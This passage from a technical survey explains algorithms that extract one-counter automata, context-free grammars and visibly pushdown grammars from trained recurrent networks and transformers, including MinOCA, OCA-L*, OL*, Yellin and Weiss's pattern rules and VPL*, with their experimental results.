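
Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, avoid the wait with an algorithm called MinOCA. They tag each symbol with the result of the zero test just before it. With the automaton for a^n b^n, and with 0 for zero and + for above zero, the tagged strings are:

```
ab       →  a0 b0
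aabb     →  a0 a0 b+ b0
aaabbb   →  a0 a0 a+ b+ b+ b0
```

A finite automaton can check tagged strings without counting anything: some a's, then some b's tagged +, then a single b tagged 0. The counter does the rest by determining the tags. The learner therefore only has to find a small finite automaton over the tagged symbols and add the counter changes to its transitions. MinOCA does this in five steps:

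1. It fills in a table with a row for each string under study and a column for each ending. Each entry records whether the target accepts the string plus the ending, whether the counter is then at zero, and how each possible next symbol would change it. Each row also records the counter's value after the string.
2. It extends the table until it is complete up to some counter value d. Every one-symbol extension whose counter is at most d must have the same row as a string already listed, and listed strings with equal rows must still have equal rows after any further symbol.
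3. It passes the tagged strings to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints. The solver finds the smallest finite automaton that classifies them all correctly. Two strings may share a state only if their counters respond to each symbol in the same way, unless one counter is at zero and the other is not.
4. It reads the counter changes off the table and attaches them to the transitions.
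5. It proposes the result. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher returns a shortest string on which the two machines disagree about acceptance or about the counter's value. MinOCA adds every prefix of this string to the table, raises d if the counter went higher, and starts again.

On a^n b^n, the first proposed automaton has only three states, and none of them records that a string began with b. It therefore accepts `bab`, and this counterexample leads to a better proposal.

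If the counters of two such automata with K states must agree on every string, the teacher can compare the automata in time proportional to K^5. Without this requirement, the known method takes time proportional to K^26. MinOCA needs at most n^5 + 1 equivalence queries for a target with n states. It uses the SAT solver because finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is NP-hard.

Mathew and colleagues compared MinOCA with the algorithm of Bruyère and colleagues on randomly generated automata, with a limit of five minutes each. They chose automata that accept the same words by state alone as by state and zero counter, because the two programs use different acceptance conventions. The table gives the number learned out of 400.

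| States in the target | Bruyère and colleagues | MinOCA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 247 | 400 |
| 7 | 87 | 400 |
| 10 | 37 | 400 |
| 12 | 29 | 361 |
| 15 | 13 | 31 |

For targets with ten states, MinOCA learned automata with 8 states on average, compared with 41 for the older program, and used an average of 3.3 equivalence queries. Its longest counterexample averaged about five letters. The SAT solver takes nearly all the running time, so performance drops sharply beyond twelve states.

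### OPNI and OCA-L\*: merging states instead

*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a faster method that doesn't guarantee the smallest result. Its algorithm, OPNI, learns from a fixed sample of accepted and rejected strings, with the counter's value after every prefix. OPNI tags the symbols as MinOCA does, then builds a tree-shaped automaton in which every prefix of an accepted string has its own state. It then goes through pairs of states, starting with those that the shortest strings reach, and merges each pair if the merged automaton still rejects everything it should.

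The counter readings prevent wrong merges. In the automaton for a^n b^n, the counter is at zero both at the start and after the first `a`, but the first `a` leaves it at zero and the second raises it to 1, so OPNI must keep these two states apart. It can merge the states after `aa` and `aaa`, which creates the loop that lets the automaton read any number of a's.

OCA-L\* is MinOCA with OPNI in place of the SAT solver. In tests with the same five-minute limit, it learned much larger automata than MinOCA, which failed on most targets with more than 12 states. The difference was greater for visibly one-counter automata, for which Guha and colleagues allowed 20 minutes. OCA-L\* learned most of those with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100, while MinOCA learned none with more than 20. OCA-L\* worked well on these random targets, but it might never finish on others because OPNI may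 return ever larger automata.

### OL\*: learning without counter readings

In 2025, Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith introduced OL\*, the first algorithm to learn one-counter automata in polynomial time. It uses membership queries and equivalence queries that return a shortest counterexample, but no counter-value queries. It also handles automata with resets, which can recognise languages that automata without resets cannot, such as a^m b^n c a^k b^k c with m greater than n. Here the automaton must discard what remains of the first count before it starts the second.

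OL\* guesses the number of states, n, starting from 1, and for each guess it does the following:

1. It uses L\* to learn a finite automaton that agrees with the target on all strings up to a certain length, which is a polynomial in n.
2. It picks states of this automaton that only fairly long strings can reach. The shortest string that leads to such a state must repeat some block many times. Repeating the block more often gives a series of strings that lead the target to one and the same state, with the counter rising by a fixed amount each time. OL\* can't see which block has this property, so it tries all the candidates.
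3. It gives all the states in the series one colour, then reads each symbol from all of them at once. If the resulting series is an already coloured one, possibly shifted along by a few places, the shift is the change in the counter. Otherwise the new series gets a new colour. If there are more than n³ colours, OL\* gives up on that block and tries the next.
4. It builds a one-counter automaton with the colours as states, adds copies of the states near the start, and proposes the result. If the teacher rejects it, OL\* increases n.

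For a^n b^n, the series might be the states after 50, 51, 52 and more a's. Another a shifts this series up by one place, so a adds 1. A b gives a new series, in which 49, 50, 51 and more b's are still required. Another b shifts this new series down by one place, so b subtracts 1. For PrimeMatch, the strings that continue with p₂ need two colours for the b's, and those that continue with p₃ need three. The number of colours grows with the sum of the primes, and the learner does not need to see the whole pattern repeat.

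OL\* runs in polynomial time but isn't practical. For a target with two states, the bounds in the proof require a finite automaton that is correct on all strings up to a length of more than 10^27. Mathew and colleagues describe the polynomials as "extremely large for practical use" and say they made no attempt to reduce them.

### What a trained network can answer

Nobody appears to have used a trained network as the teacher for any of these algorithms. MinOCA and OCA-L\* learned from randomly generated automata, and Bruyère and colleagues added a task on validating JSON data streams. A network could answer some of the queries easily, but not all of them:

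| Query | Needed by | Answer from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | All | Run the network on the string |
| Counter value | Bruyère and colleagues, MinOCA, OCA-L\* | Read the counting cell, rescale, shift and round |
| Shortest counterexample | MinOCA, OCA-L\*, OL\* | Search all strings in order of length |
| Equivalence | All | None, because no finite search can confirm it |

Exhaustive search is feasible for short strings. There are about two million strings of a's and b's up to length 20, few enough to run through a small network, and MinOCA's counterexamples were much shorter than that on average. The same runs can compare the counter values. But there are about two trillion strings up to length 40, and a search up to length 20 tests a^n b^n only up to n = 10. Longer strings have to come from hand-made test sets like those for behavioural testing.

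Another option is to adapt the search in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, which compares a proposed automaton with a finite partition of the network's state space. An algorithm can still make this comparison when the proposed automaton has a counter. But the partition defines a finite automaton, which can never be equivalent to a correct one-counter automaton for a^n b^n, so the search would always have another disagreement to check and another region to split. It would need a time limit, and it might not find the shortest counterexample.

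Finding too many counterexamples is also a risk. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n went wrong just above n = 256. If a search returned that error, MinOCA would add more than 500 prefixes to its table and look for an automaton that reproduces the error, which is far beyond what its solver can handle. The experimenter therefore has to choose in advance the length up to which the automaton should match the network.

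MinOCA seems best for a^n b^n, whose automaton has only five states, and OCA-L\* seems best for larger machines. If someone found a practical version of OL\*, it would suit GRUs and transformers, whose counters are harder to read.

The learner may not even need counter readings for a^n b^n and Dyck-1. If every string ends with an extra marker symbol, a visibly one-counter automaton can recognise both languages, because it can test the counter when it reads the marker. The learner then computes the count from the symbols. This assumes that the network counts each symbol as expected. MinOCA also ignores strings whose running total falls below zero, so it would not detect a network that wrongly accepts `abb`.

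### More than one counter

Much less is known about machines with several counters, which a^n b^n c^n and the shuffles require. Fahmy and Roos (1996), in *Efficient Learning of Real Time Two-Counter Automata (Extended Abstract)*, extend their earlier method to two counters. They use a modified L\* to learn an initial finite automaton with n states, then decompose it in time proportional to n^5.5, or about 10^11 steps for 100 states. No later algorithm for two or more counters seems to exist.

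One obstacle is that no algorithm can answer equivalence queries for all two-counter automata. Such an automaton can simulate any computer program, one step per input symbol, and accept when the program halts. Deciding whether it is equivalent to an automaton that rejects every input would therefore solve the halting problem.

This matters less when the teacher is a network, since a network can't answer equivalence queries exactly anyway. The tagging in MinOCA and OPNI also extends naturally to two counters. Each symbol would carry two zero tests instead of one, and the solver or merging procedure would still look for an ordinary finite automaton. Counter readings would be no harder to obtain from an LSTM with two clean counting cells than from an LSTM with one. But the guarantees on the number of queries would no longer hold, because they depend on short counterexamples that exist for one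 counter but not, in general, for two.

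## Recovering a grammar from a sequence of finite automata

Neither L\* alone nor the learners of one-counter automata can learn Dyck-2. But when L\* is run on a network trained on brackets, it produces many automata before it stops, and each one usually extends the last in the same way. Yellin and Weiss (2021) infer a grammar from these repeated extensions in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

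### The series of automata

The clearest series is the one from the bracket-trained GRU and LSTM in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The counterexample `))` corrected a flawed first automaton, then `(())` led to depth 2, `((()))` to depth 3, and so on. Without the letters between the brackets, which leave the state unchanged, and the reject state, the automata look like this:

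```
depth 1:   0 –(→ 1              depth 2:   0 –(→ 1 –(→ 2
           0 ←)– 1                         0 ←)– 1 ←)– 2
```

State 0 is both the initial and the accepting state. Each additional level of depth adds one state at the end of the chain and two transitions, one for each bracket.

The automata followed this pattern because the counterexamples contained almost nothing but the brackets needed to reach a new depth. For the LSTM, the search through the network's state space found `(())` in 1.6 seconds and the deepest counterexample in 14 seconds. Random sampling took 57.5 seconds to find its first nested counterexample, `tg(gu()uh)`, and nearly four minutes to find the next, `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`. For the GRU, the pattern ended with the unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts. The next automaton resembled the earlier ones but no longer recognised balanced brackets to any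 depth.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) describes a network trained to output 1 − (1/2)^N for a balanced string with brackets nested N deep, such as 3/4 for `((3)(7))`, and 0 for an unbalanced string. After negligible weights were removed, the weighted automata extracted from the network also recognised balanced brackets only up to a certain depth.

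L\* queries a recogniser, so a network that predicts the next symbol must first be converted into one. An extended version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2022) does this with a threshold t. The network counts as accepting a string if it gives each symbol in turn, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least t. A threshold on the probability of the whole string would work badly, because that probability shrinks as strings get longer.

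With t = 0.1, Weiss and colleagues extracted automata for a^n b^n from an LSTM and reached n = 20 within 400 seconds. L\* took most of that time. The search found each counterexample in under 5 seconds, but L\* needed 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three automata.

They also trained a GRU on Dyck-3 with three neutral letters. The counterexamples first introduced pairs such as `()` and `{}`, then added one new nesting at a time, such as `({})` or `[{}]`. After 128 seconds, L\* had reached its 24th automaton, which had 26 states. It accepted `{([])}()` but did not yet accept the nesting in `({()})`. The 25th automaton had 47 states, because L\* had begun to reproduce the GRU's mistakes, such as accepting `[([a]])`. When the group instead drew counterexamples of up to 100 symbols from the GRU's own predictions, the first had 57 symbols, and L\* could not build another automaton from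 it within the 400-second limit.

### Patterns and join states

Yellin and Weiss assume that each automaton in the sequence adds a small piece, called a pattern, to the previous one. A pattern is a finite automaton with one initial state and one accepting state, called the exit state. In a non-circular pattern, the two states differ, no path returns to the initial state, and none leaves the exit state. In a circular pattern, they are the same state, so the pattern can repeat any number of times.

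Two non-circular patterns can combine in two ways. Serial composition merges the exit state of the first with the initial state of the second, so the patterns for a and b become a pattern for `ab`. Circular composition also merges the exit state of the second with the initial state of the first, which turns the patterns for `(` and `)` into a loop that accepts any number of `()` pairs, including none:

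```
serial:     0 –a→ 1 –b→ 2       join state 1
circular:   0 –(→ 1 –)→ 0       join state 1
```

The state at which the first pattern ends and the second begins is the join state. It marks the place where further material can go in the middle. Three types of rule build automata from patterns:

- **A start rule** supplies the first automaton. If its pattern is circular, the rule can also attach that pattern to the initial state later, as an additional loop.
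- **A loop rule** attaches a circular pattern to the join state of a composed pattern. The automaton can then go round the new loop any number of times between the two halves.
- **A path rule** attaches a non-circular pattern to the join state. The automaton must be able to read this pattern only once, so its exit state stays separate from the join state. The exit state instead receives copies of the transitions that lead from the join state into the second half.

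No rule may give a state two transitions on the same symbol, because the automaton must stay deterministic. A string belongs to the language of a set of rules if at least one automaton built with those rules accepts it.

### Deriving a^n b^n from two rules

For a^n b^n with n at least 1, a start rule supplies the pattern `ab`, and a path rule inserts another `ab` at the join state of an existing one. The first three automata are:

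```
A1:   0 –a→ 1
            |b
            ↓
            2

A2:   0 –a→ 1 –a→ 3
            |b    |b
            ↓     ↓
            2 ←b– 4

A3:   0 –a→ 1 –a→ 3 –a→ 5
            |b    |b    |b
            ↓     ↓     ↓
            2 ←b– 4 ←b– 6
```

State 2 is the accepting state throughout. In A1, the join state is 1. The path rule attaches a new copy of `ab` there, running from state 1 through new state 3 to new state 4. State 1 leads to state 2 on `b`, so state 4 also gets a transition to state 2 on `b`. A2 therefore accepts `ab` and `aabb`.

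The new copy has its own join state, 3, where the rule applies next. State 3 leads to state 4 on b, so the latest exit state, 6, also leads to state 4 on b, and A3 accepts `aaabbb` as well. The rule can't apply at state 1 again because that state already has a transition on a, so these two rules produce only one series. Its i-th automaton accepts a^n b^n for n from 1 to i.

Other non-circular patterns can replace a and b. For example, with `bb` in place of b, the same two rules generate strings with twice as many b's as a's.

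Dyck-2 needs six rules: a start rule for each of the two kinds of bracket, and four loop rules that let each kind nest inside itself and the other. These rules can apply in different orders, so they generate many series. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of kinds of bracket, from 6 for Dyck-2 to 12 for Dyck-3 and 20 for Dyck-4.

### Inferring the rules

The inference algorithm reverses this process. It takes the first automaton as the starting pattern, then compares each automaton with the next:

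1. It follows both automata in parallel from their initial states. States and transitions of the later automaton that match the earlier one are old, and the rest are new.
2. It looks for an old state with new outgoing transitions, which is where the new pattern begins.
3. It identifies the exit state. If new transitions return to the state where the pattern begins, the pattern is circular. Otherwise, the exit is normally the new state from which copied transitions lead back into the old automaton. If an earlier non-circular pattern already begins at the same place, the exit may be an old state that new transitions enter but do not leave.
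4. It finds the composed pattern whose join state is the beginning of the new one, and records the corresponding loop or path rule. If the new pattern begins at the initial state of the whole automaton, it records a start rule.

When the algorithm compares A1 with A2, it finds two new states, 3 and 4. New transitions leave state 1 and none return to it, so the new pattern begins there and is not circular. State 4 leads back into the old automaton, so it is the exit, and the new pattern is `ab`. This pattern begins in the middle of A1, which is also the pattern `ab`. The algorithm therefore splits A1's pattern into a and b, with state 1 as the join state, and records the path rule. Comparing A2 with A3 gives the same rule, so two perfect automata are enough to recover a^n b^n.

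Yellin and Weiss call a set of rules a minimal generator of a series if it generates the series and has no unnecessary rules, patterns or symbols. They prove that a series has at most one minimal generator, and that the algorithm finds it if it exists.

The proof depends on the fact that no two patterns open to extension in the same automaton share a join state. This holds because a join state always lies strictly inside its own pattern, and two such patterns either meet only at an initial or exit state or are nested, in which case the outer pattern's join state never lies strictly inside the inner pattern. The place where a new piece begins therefore identifies the pattern it extends, so two minimal generators that agree on every step up to a given automaton must also use the same rule for the next step.

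The theorem does not show that a longer series would continue in the same way. The three automata above are equally consistent with a language that contains only `ab`, `aabb` and `aaabbb`. The rules extend to every n because they can always be applied again, but the data do not require this extension. Yellin and Weiss chose it deliberately because they want a grammar that also covers depths at which the network's accuracy declines.

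### From rules to a context-free grammar

Each pattern becomes a grammar symbol that generates the pattern's own strings. A start rule lets the grammar's start symbol, S, produce that symbol. A path rule allows one symbol between the two halves of a pattern, and a loop rule allows one or more. For a^n b^n the result is:

```
S → P
P → a b  |  a P b
```

The derivation S → P → aPb → aaPbb → aaabbb corresponds to the path through A3. A slightly simplified version of the grammar for Dyck-2, without the empty string, is:

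```
S  → S S    |  P  |  Q
P  → ( )    |  ( P' )
P' → P' P'  |  P  |  Q
Q  → [ ]    |  [ Q' ]
Q' → Q' Q'  |  P  |  Q
```

The grammar Yellin and Weiss print for this language omits the productions for `( )` and `[ ]`, although their general construction includes them. Without these productions, no derivation could end.

The conversion can produce needlessly large grammars. Dyck-2 can be written with one grammar symbol and four productions, but the conversion uses 10 symbols and 12 productions before any simplification. Other languages do need separate symbols. If nested brackets must alternate between round and square, as in `([([])])`, the grammar needs one symbol for a round pair, which may contain only a square pair, and another for a square pair, which may contain only a round pair.

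### Repairs for noisy series

Almost every series that Yellin and Weiss extracted contained some noise, so they added three repairs to the algorithm.

The first deals with incorrect patterns, which appear when the network misclassifies strings or when L\* produces a poor intermediate hypothesis. These patterns are fairly random and rarely repeat, so the repaired algorithm goes through the whole series before inferring any rules, counts how often each pattern appears as a new piece, and discards those that appear only once. Results were much worse without this filter, while higher thresholds often removed correct patterns.

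L\* may also add several patterns in one step. If they begin at different states and do not overlap, the algorithm can separate them by following the new transitions from each of those states. Separating them is harder when L\* attaches one new pattern to another, but Yellin and Weiss solved one common case. Suppose a new piece reads `(`, any number of letters and then `)`, with the letters forming a loop at a middle state. If a later step attaches another pattern to that middle state, the state must be a join state. Neither half of a composed pattern may have a loop at the join state, so the letters must have been a separate pattern. The algorithm then replaces the rule it recorded for the piece with two rules, one for the brackets and one for the letters.

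The third repair is needed because L\* builds the first few automata from only very short strings, so they are often completely wrong. The algorithm finds the start rules last, by looking at the initial state of the final automaton for patterns that have already passed the vote. It can therefore miss a start rule whose pattern never occurs anywhere else. For example, it can miss the start rule of the language `xaby`, `xaabby`, `xaaabbby` and so on, because x and y appear only once per string and only `ab` repeats.

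### Results on fifteen languages

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages that their rules can express. For each, they drew 10,000 strings from a grammar, divided them into training and validation sets, and trained a two-layer LSTM with hidden dimension 10 to predict the next symbol. They then ran L\* for up to 1,000 seconds. If it stopped too early, they divided the network's state space more finely or sampled strings from the network to look for another counterexample.

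In the table, a vertical bar means "or", so X = a|b allows either letter each time. "Votes" gives the fewest and the most times that any retained pattern appeared as a new piece.

| Language | Automata | Patterns found | Patterns kept | Votes | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X^n Y^n, X = a, Y = b | 18 | 1 | 1 | 16 | Correct |
| X^n Y^n, X = a\|b, Y = c\|d | 16 | 1 | 1 | 14 | Correct |
| X^n Y^n, X = ab\|cd, Y = ef\|gh | 14 | 6 | 4 | 2–4 | Wrong |
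| X^n Y^n, X = ab, Y = cd | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Correct |
| X^n Y^n, X = abc, Y = def | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Correct |
| X^n Y^n, X = ab\|c, Y = de\|f | 22 | 9 | 4 | 3–16 | Wrong |
| Dyck-2 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Correct |
| Dyck-3 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 2–9 | Partly correct |
| Dyck-4 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 5–8 | Correct |
| Dyck-1 with brackets abcde and vwxyz | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Correct |
| Dyck-1 with brackets ab\|c and de\|f | 24 | 6 | 3 | 5–12 | Wrong |
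| Alternating round and square brackets | 28 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Correct |
| Dyck-1 with neutral a, b, c | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Correct |
| Dyck-2 with neutral a, b, c | 17 | 5 | 2 | 5–7 | Correct |
| Dyck-1 with neutral d and abc | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3–6 | Wrong |

Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. Yellin and Weiss inspected each grammar and compared it with the one that had generated the training strings. The scores therefore show how often the method recovered the intended language, but do not directly measure how well a grammar matches its network.

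Three of the four failures involved alternatives of more than one symbol, such as ab|cd. L\* often found these alternatives in separate steps. In the series for X = ab|cd and Y = ef|gh, `ef` first appeared in the seventh automaton and `gh` in the eighth, and the grammar-recovery algorithm could not combine the two steps into a single rule. The ninth step then added almost 30 states, and the algorithm could infer nothing useful from them.

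Alternatives of one symbol each did not cause this problem, probably because interchangeable symbols a and b lead to the same state, so any ending that L\* uses to test one also works for the other. But after the first letter of `ab` or `cd`, the two alternatives need different endings, and L\* may not have both yet.

In Dyck-3, some nestings appeared too rarely in the series, so the grammar lacked several productions. It also contained one incorrect production, based on a wrong pattern that had appeared twice. Raising the vote threshold to three removed this production. But the correct grammar for Dyck-1 with neutral a, b and c depended on a single pattern that also appeared twice, so the higher threshold would have deleted it.

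The algorithm recovered Dyck-4 in full but not the simpler Dyck-3, which suggests that chance played a part. Each result comes from one network and one series of automata. Yellin and Weiss propose training several networks on the same language and keeping the rules that appear in a significant number of runs.

The remaining failure was Dyck-1 with d and `abc` as neutral additions. The extracted automata required a single d between every pair of brackets, and the algorithm reproduced this requirement in the grammar. Other errors in the sequence led to patterns with unbalanced brackets. If the LSTM also required the d, that part of the grammar described the network correctly, though not the training language.

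### Languages the rules cannot express

The rules can describe every Dyck language, including versions in which regular expressions replace the individual brackets. They can also specify which brackets may appear inside which. But they can describe only context-free languages, so they cannot describe a^n b^n c^n or Shuffle-2.

The rules cannot describe some context-free languages either, such as a^n x b^n, which contains `x`, `axb`, `aaxbb` and so on. A path or loop rule adds optional material between two parts of a string that the automaton already accepts. `axb` can split into `a` and `xb` or into `ax` and `b`, so after any insertion the string still ends in `xb` or begins with `ax`. The next string in the language, `aaxbb`, does neither. The same problem arises when starting with a longer string. The rules can, however, describe the combined language of a^n b^n and a^n x b^n, in which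 the x is optional.

The palindromes with a marked centre, such as `abxba`, are also inexpressible, although a deterministic pushdown automaton recognises them easily.

A different obstacle prevents path rules from building even-length palindromes of 0s and 1s without a marker. A rule would have to insert `00` into the middle of `00`, but the join state already has a transition on 0 and the inserted pattern would need a second one. The rule can therefore never apply, and the automaton never accepts `0000`. Yellin and Weiss suspect that the rules cannot express any context-free language that requires a nondeterministic pushdown automaton. Nondeterministic finite automata would permit the second transition, but a series of automata could then have more than one explanation, which would complicate the inference.

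## Recovering a pushdown grammar by learning tree automata

Yellin and Weiss infer a grammar from the finite automata that L\* produces as it runs. In *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021), Barbot, Bollig and colleagues learn a grammar more directly, but they need an alphabet already divided into push, pop and neutral symbols. With this division, each well-nested string corresponds to exactly one tree, and a finite tree automaton can recognise the trees of a visibly pushdown language. Their algorithm, VPL\*, learns this automaton with a version of L\* for trees, then mechanically converts it into a grammar.

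### From strings to trees

Let a be an opening bracket and b a closing one. Three rules turn a string into a tree:

- The empty string becomes a leaf, written □.
- A neutral symbol followed by a string w becomes a node with one child, the tree for w.
- A string of the form a w₁ b w₂, in which this b closes this a, becomes a node a with two children. The left child is the tree for w₁, the part inside the brackets. The right child is a node b, whose own child is the tree for w₂, the part after them.

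In `aabb` the last b closes the first a, so w₁ is `ab` and w₂ is empty. The tree is a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)), or as a drawing:

```
          a
        /   \
       a     b
      / \    |
     □   b   □
         |
         □
```

Reading the labels from the top down, left branches before right, gives back `aabb`. The tree for `abab` is a(□, b(a(□, b(□)))), with the second pair of brackets below the first b. In both trees every opening bracket is directly above its closing bracket, however far apart the two are in the string. A device that compares neighbouring nodes can therefore check brackets without a stack.

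The rules ignore the kind of bracket, so `([)]` also has a tree, in which `)` closes `[` and `]` closes `(`. The learner must learn from the network that Dyck-2 excludes this string. Below, a string is "well-nested" if its pushes and pops balance as in Dyck-1, whatever their kinds, so `([)]` is well-nested but `())(` is not.

### One table and one hypothesis for Dyck-1

A deterministic tree automaton works from the leaves up. It assigns each leaf a state determined by the leaf's label, then assigns each internal node a state determined by the node's label and its children's states. It accepts the tree if the root receives an accepting state.

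VPL\* learns such an automaton with TL\*, an extension of L\* by Drewes and Högberg. Trees replace the access words of L\*, and contexts, which are trees with one hole, replace the test words. To fill each entry in its table, the learner puts a tree into the hole of a context. If the result encodes a well-nested string, the learner runs the network on that string and enters 1 if the network accepts it or 0 if the network rejects it. If the result does not encode a well-nested string, the learner enters 0 without running the network. da Silva and Yovine call this rule the gate.

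At first the only context is a bare hole, and b(□) and a(□, □) look the same because the gate gives both a 0. If b(□) represents both of them, the first hypothesis wrongly accepts a(□, a(□, □)), since it accepts a(□, b(□)). This counterexample supplies a second context, a(□, hole), which separates the two trees:

| Tree | Bare hole | a(□, hole) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ | 1 | 0 | W |
| b(□) | 0 | 1 | B |
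| a(□, □) | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| a(□, b(□)) | 1 | 0 | W |
| b(b(□)) | 0 | 0 | Reject |
| a(b(□), □) | 0 | 0 | Reject |

Trees with equal rows share a state. W stands for a complete well-nested string, and B for a closing bracket with a well-nested string after it. The remaining combinations all lead to the reject state, so the hypothesis is:

```
□         →  W   (accepting)
b(W)      →  B
a(W, B)   →  W
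all else  →  Reject
```

On the tree for `aabb`, the automaton assigns W to the leaves, B to the inner b, W to the inner a, B to the outer b, and W to the top node, so it accepts.

To obtain a grammar, VPL\* looks for every way in which a push node and the pop node beneath it can combine. Here there is only one: a(W, b(W)) receives W. The leaf supplies the empty string, and the grammar has two rules:

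```
W  →  (empty)  |  a W b W
```

This is Dyck-1. Filling in the table required running the network on only two strings, the empty string and `ab`, and every 0 in the table came from the gate.

Dyck-2 requires one more state and one more rule. The trees for `)` and `]` get different rows, because only the first completes a pair with `(`, and the grammar becomes W → (empty) | ( W ) W | [ W ] W. VPL\* can also learn a^n x b^n, which the pattern rules of Yellin and Weiss cannot express, by treating x as neutral. It cannot learn palindromes because, as Barbot and colleagues point out, they do not form a visibly pushdown language.

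### Searching for counterexamples with A\*

To test a hypothesis, Barbot and colleagues combine A\* search with random sampling. A\* finds a short path through a large graph by repeatedly extending the unfinished path with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. In VPL\*, each string traces a path through the recurrent network's internal state, and the goal is a string on which the network and the hypothesis disagree. How much time this saves depends on the estimate. A poor estimate can lead the search away from disagreements that random sampling can still find. Random sampling is also simpler and, as Weiss notes in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models* (2021), does not require a recurrent network.

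Barbot and colleagues tested VPL\* on recurrent networks from earlier studies and described the results as good but preliminary. They had not compared VPL\* with algorithms that learn a visibly pushdown automaton directly, such as Malte Isberner's. When a reader asked about this, they replied that direct algorithms might need fewer queries for some languages, because the pushdown automaton can be smaller than the tree automaton. Other researchers had no public code until da Silva and Yovine released their own implementation in 2026.

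### Sampling trees instead

da Silva and Yovine replaced the A\* search with random trees. At the i-th equivalence query, their version draws n(i) trees and compares the hypothesis with the table's rule for filling in entries:

```
n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)
```

Here ε is the largest share of trees on which the experimenter will tolerate errors, and δ is the tolerated risk of approving a hypothesis that is worse than that. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of trees passes n independent tests with a probability below e^(−εn). For n(i) tests this bound equals δ/2^i, and the bounds for all queries in a run add up to at most δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query needs 74 trees and the second 88. With both at 0.005, they need 1,199 and 1,337.

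This test uses only the network's accept or reject decisions, so it works with transformers, which have no running state for the A\* search to explore.

The guarantee is weak for non-empty well-nested strings, because it concerns random trees and very few of those encode such strings. There are about 1.1 billion trees over a and b of depth 5 or less (counting a lone leaf as depth 0), and only 22 of them encode well-nested strings. If the sampler instead builds each tree node by node, choosing a leaf, a or b with equal probability, about 1.3 per cent encode a non-empty well-nested string. Either way, a hypothesis could be wrong on every such string and stay within a tolerance of 5 per cent. Evidence that the grammar is right on these strings must come mainly from the table, where the learner builds well-nested trees systematically.

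### Running the network on ill-nested strings

The gate blocks two sorts of tree, and da Silva and Yovine treat them differently. The last column shows the learner they call hybrid.

| Tree | String it spells | VPL\* | Hybrid learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | `aabb` | Runs the network | Runs the network |
| a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | `aabb` | Enters 0 | Enters 0 |
| a(a(□, b(□)), □) | `aab` | Enters 0 | Runs the network |

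The second tree spells `aabb` but is not its encoding, because the children of the inner a are in the wrong order. Blocking it loses no information, since the first tree already records how the network handles `aabb`. Allowing trees like it would fill the table with duplicates and make the learner treat equivalent states as distinct.

The third tree is different because `aab` is ill-nested. No tree encodes `aab`, so VPL\* never tests whether the network accepts it. da Silva and Yovine address this in two ways. The first leaves the learning unchanged but runs the network on each ill-nested string that the gate blocks and records the result. The second, the hybrid learner, also enters the result in the table. Its tree automaton therefore describes the network on ill-nested strings too, although the grammar derived from it still generates only well-nested ones.

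They use "witness" to mean an ill-nested string that the network accepts, and they treat a single witness as proof that the network's language is not visibly pushdown. This holds for the grammars that VPL\* produces, but not for visibly pushdown automata in general. Under the definition in *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024), popping an empty stack leaves it unchanged, and the automaton may finish with symbols still on the stack. Such an automaton can accept `aab`, or even every string.

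Before turning to a neural network, da Silva and Yovine tried both learners on artificial targets whose languages they knew. For the 15 visibly pushdown languages from the 2021 experiments, the targets rejected all 24,228 ill-nested strings, as they should, and the two learners produced automata of the same size, with at most four states. Two further targets accepted ill-nested strings on purpose. One accepted everything, and the other accepted Dyck-1 strings with or without an extra `)` in front:

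| Target | Learner | States | Ill-nested strings tried | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | VPL\* | 2 | 684 | 684 |
| | Hybrid | 21 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Dyck-1 with an optional `)` in front | VPL\* | 2 | 708 | 134 |
| | Hybrid | 12 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | VPL\* | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| | Hybrid | 53 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

For the target with the optional bracket, every witness had too many closing brackets and none had too many opening ones, which showed directly how the target differed from Dyck-1.

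### The Dyck-1 transformer

The transformer in the last two rows comes from Molinolo De Ferrari's thesis (2024), *Exploring Attention Patterns and Neural Activations in Transformer Architectures for Sequence Classification*. It classifies whole strings of round brackets as balanced or not. It is bidirectional, so each position can use symbols both before and after it.

VPL\* recovered exactly the two-rule grammar for Dyck-1 from this network after 136 membership queries, even though the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-nested strings that came up in the same run. The hybrid learner made 13,594 membership queries, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 ill-nested strings. Of the accepted strings, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

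The two findings are compatible because Dyck-1 has only one kind of bracket, so every well-nested string belongs to it. VPL\* queries the network only on well-nested strings, and it will return the Dyck-1 grammar for any network that accepts all the strings it tries. A network that accepted every string of brackets would yield the same two rules. In effect, the gate did the bracket matching, and the grammar describes the transformer only on input that was already balanced. Even for balanced input, the evidence is limited, because at most 58 of the 136 queries could have involved well-nested strings.

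With Dyck-2, the gate would reveal less of the target language. `(]` and `([)]` both have trees, so VPL\* would run the network on them and could detect that the network confuses the two kinds of bracket. It would still not detect that the network accepts `(()`, which has no tree.

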